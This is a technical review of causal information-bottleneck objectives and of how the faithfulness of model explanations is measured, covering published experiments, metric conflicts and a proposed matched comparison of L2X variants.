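The plain bottleneck has an efficient algorithm that alternates between updating the encoder and the distributions it implies. Simoes and colleagues seem too pessimistic in thinking that a causal counterpart to this algorithm would be difficult or impossible to derive. Their reason was partly that the gain, which can be negative, is not a relative entropy, but it differs from a relative entropy only by a constant. At natural frequencies, the original algorithm would work on the adjusted table.

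Simoes and colleagues used projected gradient descent instead. Each step moves the encoder's probabilities along the gradient and then to the nearest values that are non-negative and sum to 1. A version with simulated annealing sometimes jumps to a random nearby encoder to escape local minima. It always accepts a jump that lowers the loss L, and it accepts one that raises the loss by ΔL with probability exp(−ΔL/temperature). The temperature falls by 1% per step, so it accepts jumps that raise the loss less and less often. Many runs still got stuck on encoders that left some values of T unused, so Simoes and colleagues added a penalty for unused values and ran several optimisers at once.

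### Three small experiments

The experiments minimise (1−γ)·I(X;T) − γ·I_c(Y|do(T)), which is the same trade-off on a scale from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 the learned descriptions carried no information about X, and raising γ never reduced the control over Y. At γ = 1 only control counts, and the best encoder is known if T has exactly as many values as there are distinct effects. It must give each effect its own value, because entropy is concave and grouping inputs with different effects on Y therefore raises the average uncertainty after an intervention. Chalupka and colleagues had earlier defined groups of inputs with the same effect as causal macrovariables.

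When Y depended on the parity of X and nothing confounded them, the method found the right grouping in 100% of runs. The plain bottleneck did too, as expected.

In the next experiment, Y = W + (X₁+X₂)·N, where N is a coin flip and the confounder W, which is 0 or 3, also influences X₁. Setting X₁ and X₂ affects Y only through their sum, and the causal bottleneck found this sum in 98% of runs. The plain bottleneck separated (X₁,X₂) = (0,1) from (1,0), which has the same effect, and merged (0,1) with (0,0). However, under the printed equations (0,1) never occurs when W = 3, and the adjustment formula needs that case. The sum would also suit the plain bottleneck better, since it carries 0.61 bits about Y and the description that bottleneck reportedly learned carries 0.53. Either the experiment used different equations, or the optimiser missed a better solution.

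The third experiment is more convincing. It simulates mice with possible mutations at four positions of a gene, and their body mass is

Y = S + X₁ + X₂ + (2−X₃)·X₁·X₂ + noise.

S is 1 for a heavier laboratory strain and 0 for a wild-derived one. Mutations 1 and 2 each have a small effect on body mass alone and a large effect together. Mutation 3 partly prevents the large effect, and mutation 4 has no effect. Mutations 3 and 4 each occur in 70% of wild-derived mice and 30% of laboratory mice, so both are associated with low body mass. The causal bottleneck found the right four groups in 95% of runs. The table compares these groups with those the plain bottleneck learned.

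| Mutations | Effect on body mass | Group, causal bottleneck | Group, plain bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither 1 nor 2; at most one of 3 and 4 | 0 | A | A |
| Neither 1 nor 2; both 3 and 4 | 0 | A | B |
| Exactly one of 1 and 2 | 1 | B | C |
| Both 1 and 2, without 3 | 4 | C | D |
| Both 1 and 2, with 3 | 3 | D | D |

One of the plain bottleneck's four values serves to identify a strain. Among mice with both mutations 3 and 4, 84% are wild-derived, and separating this group from the other mice without mutations 1 and 2 adds 0.058 bits about body mass. Separating the mice that mutation 3 protects would add only 0.055 bits, because 9% of mice have both mutations 1 and 2. A researcher who used the plain description to choose interventions would miss the protective effect and might think that mutation 4 mattered.

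The comparison changes the weights as well as the objective, though. The plain bottleneck weights the 16 combinations of mutations by how often they occur, while the causal one weights them equally, which raises the total weight of those with both mutations 1 and 2 from 9% to 25%. With equal weights, the right grouping would score higher than the one in the table even under the plain objective, since the protective effect would contribute 0.145 bits and the strain marker 0.024. The causal objective's guarantee is more reliable because, at γ = 1, its best solution is the same for any weights that give every combination some probability.

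All three systems are tiny. The encoder is a table with one entry for each pair of x and t, which means 64 numbers for the mice. Simoes and colleagues suggest variational autoencoders for continuous variables but leave that to future work. In *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models*, Bing, Wahl and Runge (2026) avoid the table by assuming that each cause influences its effect only through a few summary numbers. Given the causal graph, they learn the summary by fitting a regression from cause to effect with a narrow middle layer, conditioning on other variables where necessary. In one example, a point in a plane influences one variable through its distance from the centre and another through its quadrant, and the method recovered both summaries. In a test where the true summary had ten numbers, the learned summary lost information if it had fewer than ten, but having more did no harm. The method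 has no β to choose, but it works only if such a summary exists.

### If Y is a model's output

These methods concern causes in the system that generated the data. Simoes and colleagues (2023) contrast their aim with that of counterfactual explanations, which show what would change a model's prediction but not what would change the real outcome. When we explain a model, the prediction matters more than the real outcome, so most of the causal techniques become either easy to apply or unnecessary.

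When X is the complete input, nothing confounds it with the output, so p(y|do(x)) = p(y|x). If inputs are also weighted by how often they naturally occur, the causal bottleneck is the same as the plain one. The best description T groups inputs that get the same output. For a classifier that is always certain, the best T with one value per class is therefore the predicted class, which compresses the input perfectly but doesn't explain the prediction. A useful explainer must restrict T to something a person can interpret. L2X makes T a few of the input's own features, and latent-factor explainers show what each factor changes in a picture.

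The causal bottleneck can differ from the plain one when X is only part of the input. The remaining features serve as Z, and running the model gives p(y|x,z) for every combination of x and z, including those that never occur in the data. If the model returns X₁ and ignores a correlated X₂, a plain bottleneck that compresses X₂ can still retain information about the output. In the causal bottleneck, every description of X₂ has zero effect, so the best T is a constant. The best T would also be a constant for either input of an exclusive-or of two fair bits, although the model uses both, because the gain shares this weakness with plain information flow.

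The objective's value is also a poor test of whether a finished explanation is right. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tried more than 30 scores on ten systems with known high-level explanations, including a transformer compiled from a short program that ranks numbers. Both the plain and the causal bottleneck objectives assigned high error even to correct explanations. They attribute this to sensitivity to details of the distribution unrelated to causal consistency. A correct description also has no fixed value to reach, because the objective is the description's length minus β times the information it retains, and both quantities vary from system to system. The objective could still be used for training, which only requires comparing descriptions of the same system.

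### Restricting what the encoder sees

Causal knowledge can also guide the choice of inputs. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) keeps plain mutual information but restricts the encoder's input to the Markov blanket of Y, which consists of the direct causes of Y, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the blanket, Y is independent of all other variables, so the restriction loses none of I(X;Y).

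The goal is to predict Y in a new setting where nobody has measured it, rather than to control it. The blanket suits that goal because it includes Y's effects. For example, a symptom helps predict a disease even though suppressing the symptom wouldn't cure the disease, so this method may keep the symptom, while the causal bottleneck would discard it. The method assumes that the relationship between Y and its blanket is the same in both settings.

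In Javidian's main example, Y depends on a few causes, and many other variables are noisy copies of the same combination of causes. In the new setting, the copies change sign. The encoder restricted to the blanket reached an R² of 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. An encoder that saw every variable scored −15.89. Javidian attributes this failure to the narrow bottleneck favouring the copies, but a theorem in the same paper implies otherwise. For linear Gaussian systems such as this, the best encoder of all the variables makes the same predictions as the best encoder of the blanket, so it gives the copies no weight. The failure must come from estimating the encoder on limited data, where near-duplicates are hard to tell apart. Knowing the graph helped a great deal here by making the right solution easier to find.

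On a simulated network of 64 genetic variables and traits, the linear version scored 0.57 after large shifts, compared with 0.12 for a neural version with the same restriction and −1.77 for an ordinary neural network. The second test used real measurements of signalling proteins, with 853 cells for training and 913 cells under a different stimulus for testing. The linear version had the best or joint best R² for eight of ten proteins, but on four of those it tied with a Bayesian network, a standard model of the whole graph. Neither test included the linear bottleneck without the restriction, so they don't show how much the restriction contributed.

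A model's output has no effects within the model, so its blanket is the set of inputs the model uses. In the two-input example, that is X₁ alone, so the restriction would solve the problem that mutual information can't. But if the inputs always agree, identifying which one belongs to the blanket requires intervening on the model, because they are indistinguishable in the data. For a neural network that uses every pixel a little, the blanket is the whole image, so the restriction removes nothing.

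## What would show that a causal objective improves faithfulness?

Many causal explainers score higher than the mutual-information baselines their designers chose. But the baselines usually also differ in their networks, training signals or tuning, any of which could explain the gap. Isolating the effect of the causal term requires two explainers that differ only in that term, and a score that neither was trained to maximise.

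### Exchanging one term

L2X would be a good starting point for such an experiment. In the plain version, a selector picks features of an input and a second network, Q, learns to predict the model's output from them, so Q approximates p(y|x_S). In the causal version, the experimenter copies the selected features into another input drawn at random from the data, runs the model on the mixture and trains Q on that output, so Q approximates p(y|do(x_S)). Both versions would use the same selector, data, random seeds, number of selected features and number of tuning trials. Training Q on random subsets of features first, as REAL-X does, would keep either selector from encoding the answer in its choice of positions.

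The entropy of the output is the same for every selection, so L2X can leave it out of the objective. Mixing inputs changes that entropy by an amount that depends on the selection, so the causal version would have to estimate it and include it. The data also need features that depend on each other. If all features were independent, information flow and mutual information would be equal for any fixed subset, and we could learn nothing about the causal term from a tie between the two versions.

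Removing the causal term does not test whether a causal objective improves faithfulness. In the ablation by Tran and colleagues, doing so also removed the only link between the latent factors and the classifier's decisions. The table shows what each published comparison changed.

| Method | What the comparison changed | Would exchanging the terms change the training? |
|---|---|---|
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' latent factors | The whole system | No, the terms are equal |
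| Tran and colleagues' binary concepts | Removed the term | No, the terms are equal |
| Lin and colleagues' OrphicX | The whole system; also removed the term, but measured only where the influence went | Yes, if each encoded factor keeps its own graph's attributes |
| Panda and colleagues' selector | The whole system, except for the design of the selector | Yes |
| INVRAT | The baseline, RNP, lacks the added penalty | Not applicable, since INVRAT keeps mutual information |
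| MCD | The whole system | Only the route to the best solution, which is the same |
| MRD | The whole system | Yes |
| CXGNN | The whole system | Not applicable, since it has no such term |
| Causal information bottleneck | Exchanged the terms, but also changed the weights on the inputs | Yes, if there is confounding |

Only the work on the causal information bottleneck replaced mutual information with a causal counterpart, and it described small simulated systems instead of explaining a model. Among methods that explain models, Panda and colleagues came closest to this comparison. They gave both selectors the same three-layer convolutional network, but trained them against different networks.

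### Each objective wins on its own measure

Even a comparison of perfectly matched explainers can mislead if the score favours one of them. Suppose a review contains the phrases "not bad" and "very good". A classifier gives the positive class a probability of 1 if its input contains either complete phrase, and 0 otherwise. An explainer may select two of these four words.

In an input containing "very good" and "not bad", an explainer trained for sufficiency selects one complete phrase, such as "very good". Keeping only that phrase preserves the prediction, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible. Deleting it leaves "not bad", which also preserves the prediction, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible. An explainer trained for comprehensiveness selects one word from each phrase, such as "not" and "good". Deleting them leaves neither phrase complete, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best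 possible. But the two words alone don't preserve the prediction, so sufficiency is 1, the worst possible.

Each explainer gets the best possible score on its own measure and the worst possible score on the other. L2X trains for sufficiency, while Panda and colleagues' selector trains for comprehensiveness, so on inputs like this one the choice of measure would decide which method scored better. Combining the scores doesn't help, because comprehensiveness minus sufficiency is 0 for all six pairs of words.

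Shanklin and colleagues prove a similar result for three measures at once. The third, infidelity, applies to explanations that give each feature i a number φ_i, and it checks whether those numbers predict how the model's score s changes when someone perturbs the input x by an amount I:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²].

The example has four binary features, and the perturbations remove one feature at a time. The table gives the results for three explanations, with the model's score rescaled so that it is 1 when all four features are present.

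| Two highest-ranked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each explanation does best on one measure, and any two measures rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 0.6, far more than removing any other single feature, so infidelity favours the explanation that gives feature 1 the most weight. But with only features 1 and 2 present, the score is just 0.05. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model's behaviour isn't odd.

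Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither better estimates nor a search for the one correct measure would resolve such conflicts. A rationale can mean that the selected features are enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depends on them, and requiring accuracy doesn't settle which. They think the choice should depend on how the explanation will be used. Their main case is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley value. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons would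 name missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would remove the full 4, which would help the applicant more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

For the modified L2X experiment, comprehensiveness would be a reasonable main score, because flow and mutual information both reward what the selected part reveals about the output. Comparing L2X's objective with Panda and colleagues' would require both scores and preferably a third. Shanklin and colleagues describe a suitable one for explanations of a fixed length. The experimenter deletes random groups of features and measures the correlation between the drop in the model's score and the share of the explanation that each group contains. With the right weights on the groups, this score ranks explanations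 by the average Shapley value of their features. In the review example, all six pairs would tie because the four words play equivalent roles.

Faithfulness concerns how the model behaves, and changing its input is the most direct way to find out. A score based on interventions can therefore be a fair test, even if it favours a causal objective. It becomes unfair when it repeats one explainer's training procedure, for example by removing features in exactly the same way.

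### Inputs the model never saw in training

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both require running the model on incomplete inputs. If a classifier was trained only on whole images, removing patches can change its output either because evidence is missing or because the image is unlike those in the training data. Suppose the classifier's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2 whenever any tenth of the image is blank. Every selection of that size then has a comprehensiveness of 0.7. A comparison with random selections would reveal this problem, because they would score 0.7 too, but not if scattered blank pixels lowered confidence more than a solid blank block did. An explainer that selects scattered pixels would then score higher than one that selects blocks, whatever the pixels showed.

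*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives examples of how erratically a classifier can respond to masked images. The image classifier ResNet50 labelled a photograph as a ladybug with a confidence of 0.46. It gave the same label when all but a small set of pixels were masked. Restoring about ten more pixels changed the label to a young newt. A set of pixels can therefore be sufficient for a label on its own but not when more of the original image is restored.

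Another of their examples shows that even two versions of sufficiency can conflict. ResNet50 recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.60. A very small set of pixels kept the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. That set would count as a complete success under the yes-or-no accuracy used to test L2X and OrphicX, but its graded sufficiency score, where lower is better, would be a poor 0.56. A larger set, both sufficient and necessary for the label, had a confidence of 0.757. Its score would be −0.157, nominally better than that of the whole image.

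Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter kind of explanation, in which the selected pixels must preserve the label when the rest of the image is masked in several ways, including by overlaying them on other images. An explanation that passes this test is less likely to depend on a peculiar response to blank pixels. The exchange experiment could similarly score both explainers with replacement values that neither was trained with.

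Retraining is another way to make masked inputs familiar. The experimenter deletes the selected features from the whole dataset, trains a new model and measures how much worse it performs. But the new model is not the one that needed explaining. If the data contain a perfect copy of a deleted feature, the new model will use the copy, and the feature will look unimportant. The retraining test therefore again measures association, which the causal objective was supposed to replace.

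### Testing the measures themselves

Since faithfulness measures can be wrong, some researchers test them on pairs of explanations where they already know which one is more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created such pairs by editing language models. They studied explanations in words rather than selected features, but several of the measures they tested delete or alter the explanation, much as comprehensiveness does.

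For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one copy of a model is made to believe that she is a researcher and another that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation that mentions research should be faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. Causal diagnosticity is the fraction of such pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations in which a measure scores the faithful one strictly higher. Guessing would achieve 0.50.

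They tested seven measures on four tasks, using two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. The table covers the five measures that apply to reasoning written before the answer. Early answering cuts the reasoning short, filler tokens replaces it with dots, and adding mistakes corrupts it. All three treat a large effect on the answer as a sign of faithfulness. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning and treats a large effect as a sign of unfaithfulness. CC-SHAP compares the input words that contributed to the answer with those that contributed to the explanation.

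| Measure | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting objects, Qwen | Counting objects, Gemma | Multi-step questions, Qwen | Multi-step questions, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
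| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

The filler-tokens measure was the best for fact-checking with Qwen and the worst with Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that part of the inconsistency comes from inputs unlike the training data, because reasoning that stops mid-sentence may disturb a model regardless of what the reasoning contains. Paraphrasing, which leaves the text fluent, was the most reliable measure. It scored above 0.50 in all eight combinations of model and task, but the difference was significant in only five. No measure was significantly better than guessing on the multi-step questions, though a small advantage would be hard to detect with 200 examples.

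Two measures with yes-or-no results did far worse than guessing. Counterfactual edits, which checks whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer, scored 0 everywhere. Simulatability, which checks whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer, never exceeded 0.08. A yes-or-no measure often gives both explanations the same result, and diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure, so these scores don't mean that the measures rated unfaithful explanations higher. When Zaman and Srivastava converted filler tokens from a graded measure to a yes-or-no one, its score for fact-checking with Qwen fell from 0.824 to 0.008. Graded scores would also be better for comparing explainers, since explanation accuracy misses every change that doesn't alter the top class.

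The results also depend on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation was less surprising to each edited model than the other explanation. It nearly always was for fact-checking, but less than half the time for the fourth task, analogies between capital cities. CC-SHAP's scores of 0.318 and 0.939 on that task are therefore hard to interpret. Even a successful edit shows only that the model has learned a fact, and the model may still use something else to answer the question.

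### What a known answer establishes

Another approach is to build a task whose relevant features the researchers know in advance. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026), in *GridVQA-X*, generate grids of coloured shapes with questions such as "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?". They define the correct explanation as the target objects that satisfy the question plus the anchors, such as the blue circle, that locate them. To justify this, they argue that changing any other object o_d to o_d′ leaves the answer y alone:

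P(y | do(o_d → o_d′)) = P(y).

This holds only for some changes, since turning a green square to the left of the circle into a red one would increase the count. If the correct answer is zero, there are no target objects to highlight, and the answer depends on every object failing to match. More importantly, y here is the correct answer, which follows from the rules of the task, so the equation would be true even if the model ignored the picture and guessed.

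Belsare and colleagues provide separate evidence about the model by training the same architecture on two datasets. In the shortcut dataset, every red square is left of the blue circle, so a model can count red squares and ignore positions. The other dataset adds red squares that aren't left of the circle, so the shortcut fails. The model trained on the shortcut data was 100% accurate on that kind of data but 49% accurate on the other dataset. It remained perfect on questions that don't involve position, which is good evidence that it had learned to ignore positions.

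The evidence about the second model is weaker. Its high accuracy on data where the listed shortcuts fail rules out those shortcuts, but doesn't show which objects affect its output. To answer correctly, a model has to check a red square on the wrong side before rejecting it, so a faithful heat map might highlight that square. Belsare and colleagues would count that highlight as an error. They could find out whether the square affects the output by moving or recolouring individual objects and running the model again.

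They applied five explanation methods to the two models and concluded that all five fail. MultiViz put about 44% of its heat map's total weight on the correct objects for both models. MultiSHAP put 68.9% there for the shortcut model and 61.6% for the other. If these figures come from each model's own dataset, the images differ as well as the models, and the second dataset contains more misleading objects to highlight. Comparing both models on the same images would be more convincing. If two models respond differently to changes in the same image, an explainer that returns the same heat map for both can't be faithful to both.

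Belsare and colleagues also criticise EMAP, which estimates how much of a prediction depends on combining the image with the text. EMAP attributed about 60% of the shortcut model's predictive power to such combinations, which they call a hallucination. But EMAP's estimate may be correct, because a model that counts red squares has to combine text and image even if it ignores the word "left". It must use the question to identify which objects to count, then find them in the image.

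Models with a mechanism fixed by construction would give a firmer test. An experimenter could add copies of some features to the data and train a network whose connections to the copies are fixed at zero. The network could not use the copies, so any credit an explainer gave them would be a mistake. The plain and causal versions of L2X should differ most on such a model, since the copies carry as much information as the originals. This would test only whether an explainer avoids irrelevant features, so another measure would be needed to test whether it finds all the relevant ones.

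### Effects instead of bits

Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, judge explanations by how much the model's output changes when a concept changes. They explain models of time series, such as heart recordings and electricity demand. An encoder describes each series with a few active concepts from a large learned dictionary, and a decoder turns the concepts back into a series. The effect of changing concept k from c_k to c_k′ is

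E[f(x)|do(c_k = c_k′)] − E[f(x)|do(c_k = c_k)],

the same kind of concept effect that Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2019. Unlike information flow, an effect has a direction and uses the units of the prediction, so it can show that removing an evening peak lowers a forecast by a certain number of megawatts. Its weakness is that it compares only averages. If a concept makes a forecast more variable without changing its average, the effect is zero while the information flow is positive.

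Oublal and colleagues prove that their approximate interventions rank concept effects correctly if the approximation error is small enough. The baseline is the same for every concept, so the error must be less than half the difference between two effects. For example, effects of 0.30 and 0.20 stay in the right order if the average error is below 0.05. On real data nobody knows this error, because it depends on what the series would have been if the concept had truly changed.

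Their faithfulness score removes the relevant concepts, decodes the remaining ones and measures the squared change in the model's output:

F = ‖f(x) − f(x̃⁻)‖²,

where x̃⁻ is the decoded series without those concepts. This is comprehensiveness applied to concepts. Decoding should produce more natural inputs than setting values to zero, but the score compares the decoded series with the original one. If the decoder is inaccurate, F is above zero even when no concept has been removed. Comparing two decoded series, one with the concepts and one without, would avoid this. On F, TimeSAE came first on three of five datasets, and CounTS, another counterfactual method, came first on the other two.

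In an ablation, removing the counterfactual term from training lowered F from 2.12 to 1.91. Removing the term that makes the encoder recover new combinations of concepts lowered it to 1.61, and removing the one that keeps the model's prediction the same after decoding lowered it to 1.31. A generator that represents the data and the model's response well mattered more for this score than the explicitly causal term. The paper attributes these results to a synthetic dataset but reports the same scores for the full method on electricity data, so it isn't clear which data the ablation used.

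The ablation also removed the counterfactual term without replacing it with mutual information, and the two may be closely related. The term uses InfoNCE, a loss that in its standard form gives a lower bound on mutual information. It rewards similar outputs when two series undergo the same intervention and different outputs when the interventions differ. If the series are independent, their outputs share only the choice of intervention, so the mutual information between the outputs can't exceed the information flow from that choice to either output. TimeSAE evaluates its explanations by the size of effects, but its training still rewards something close to information flow.
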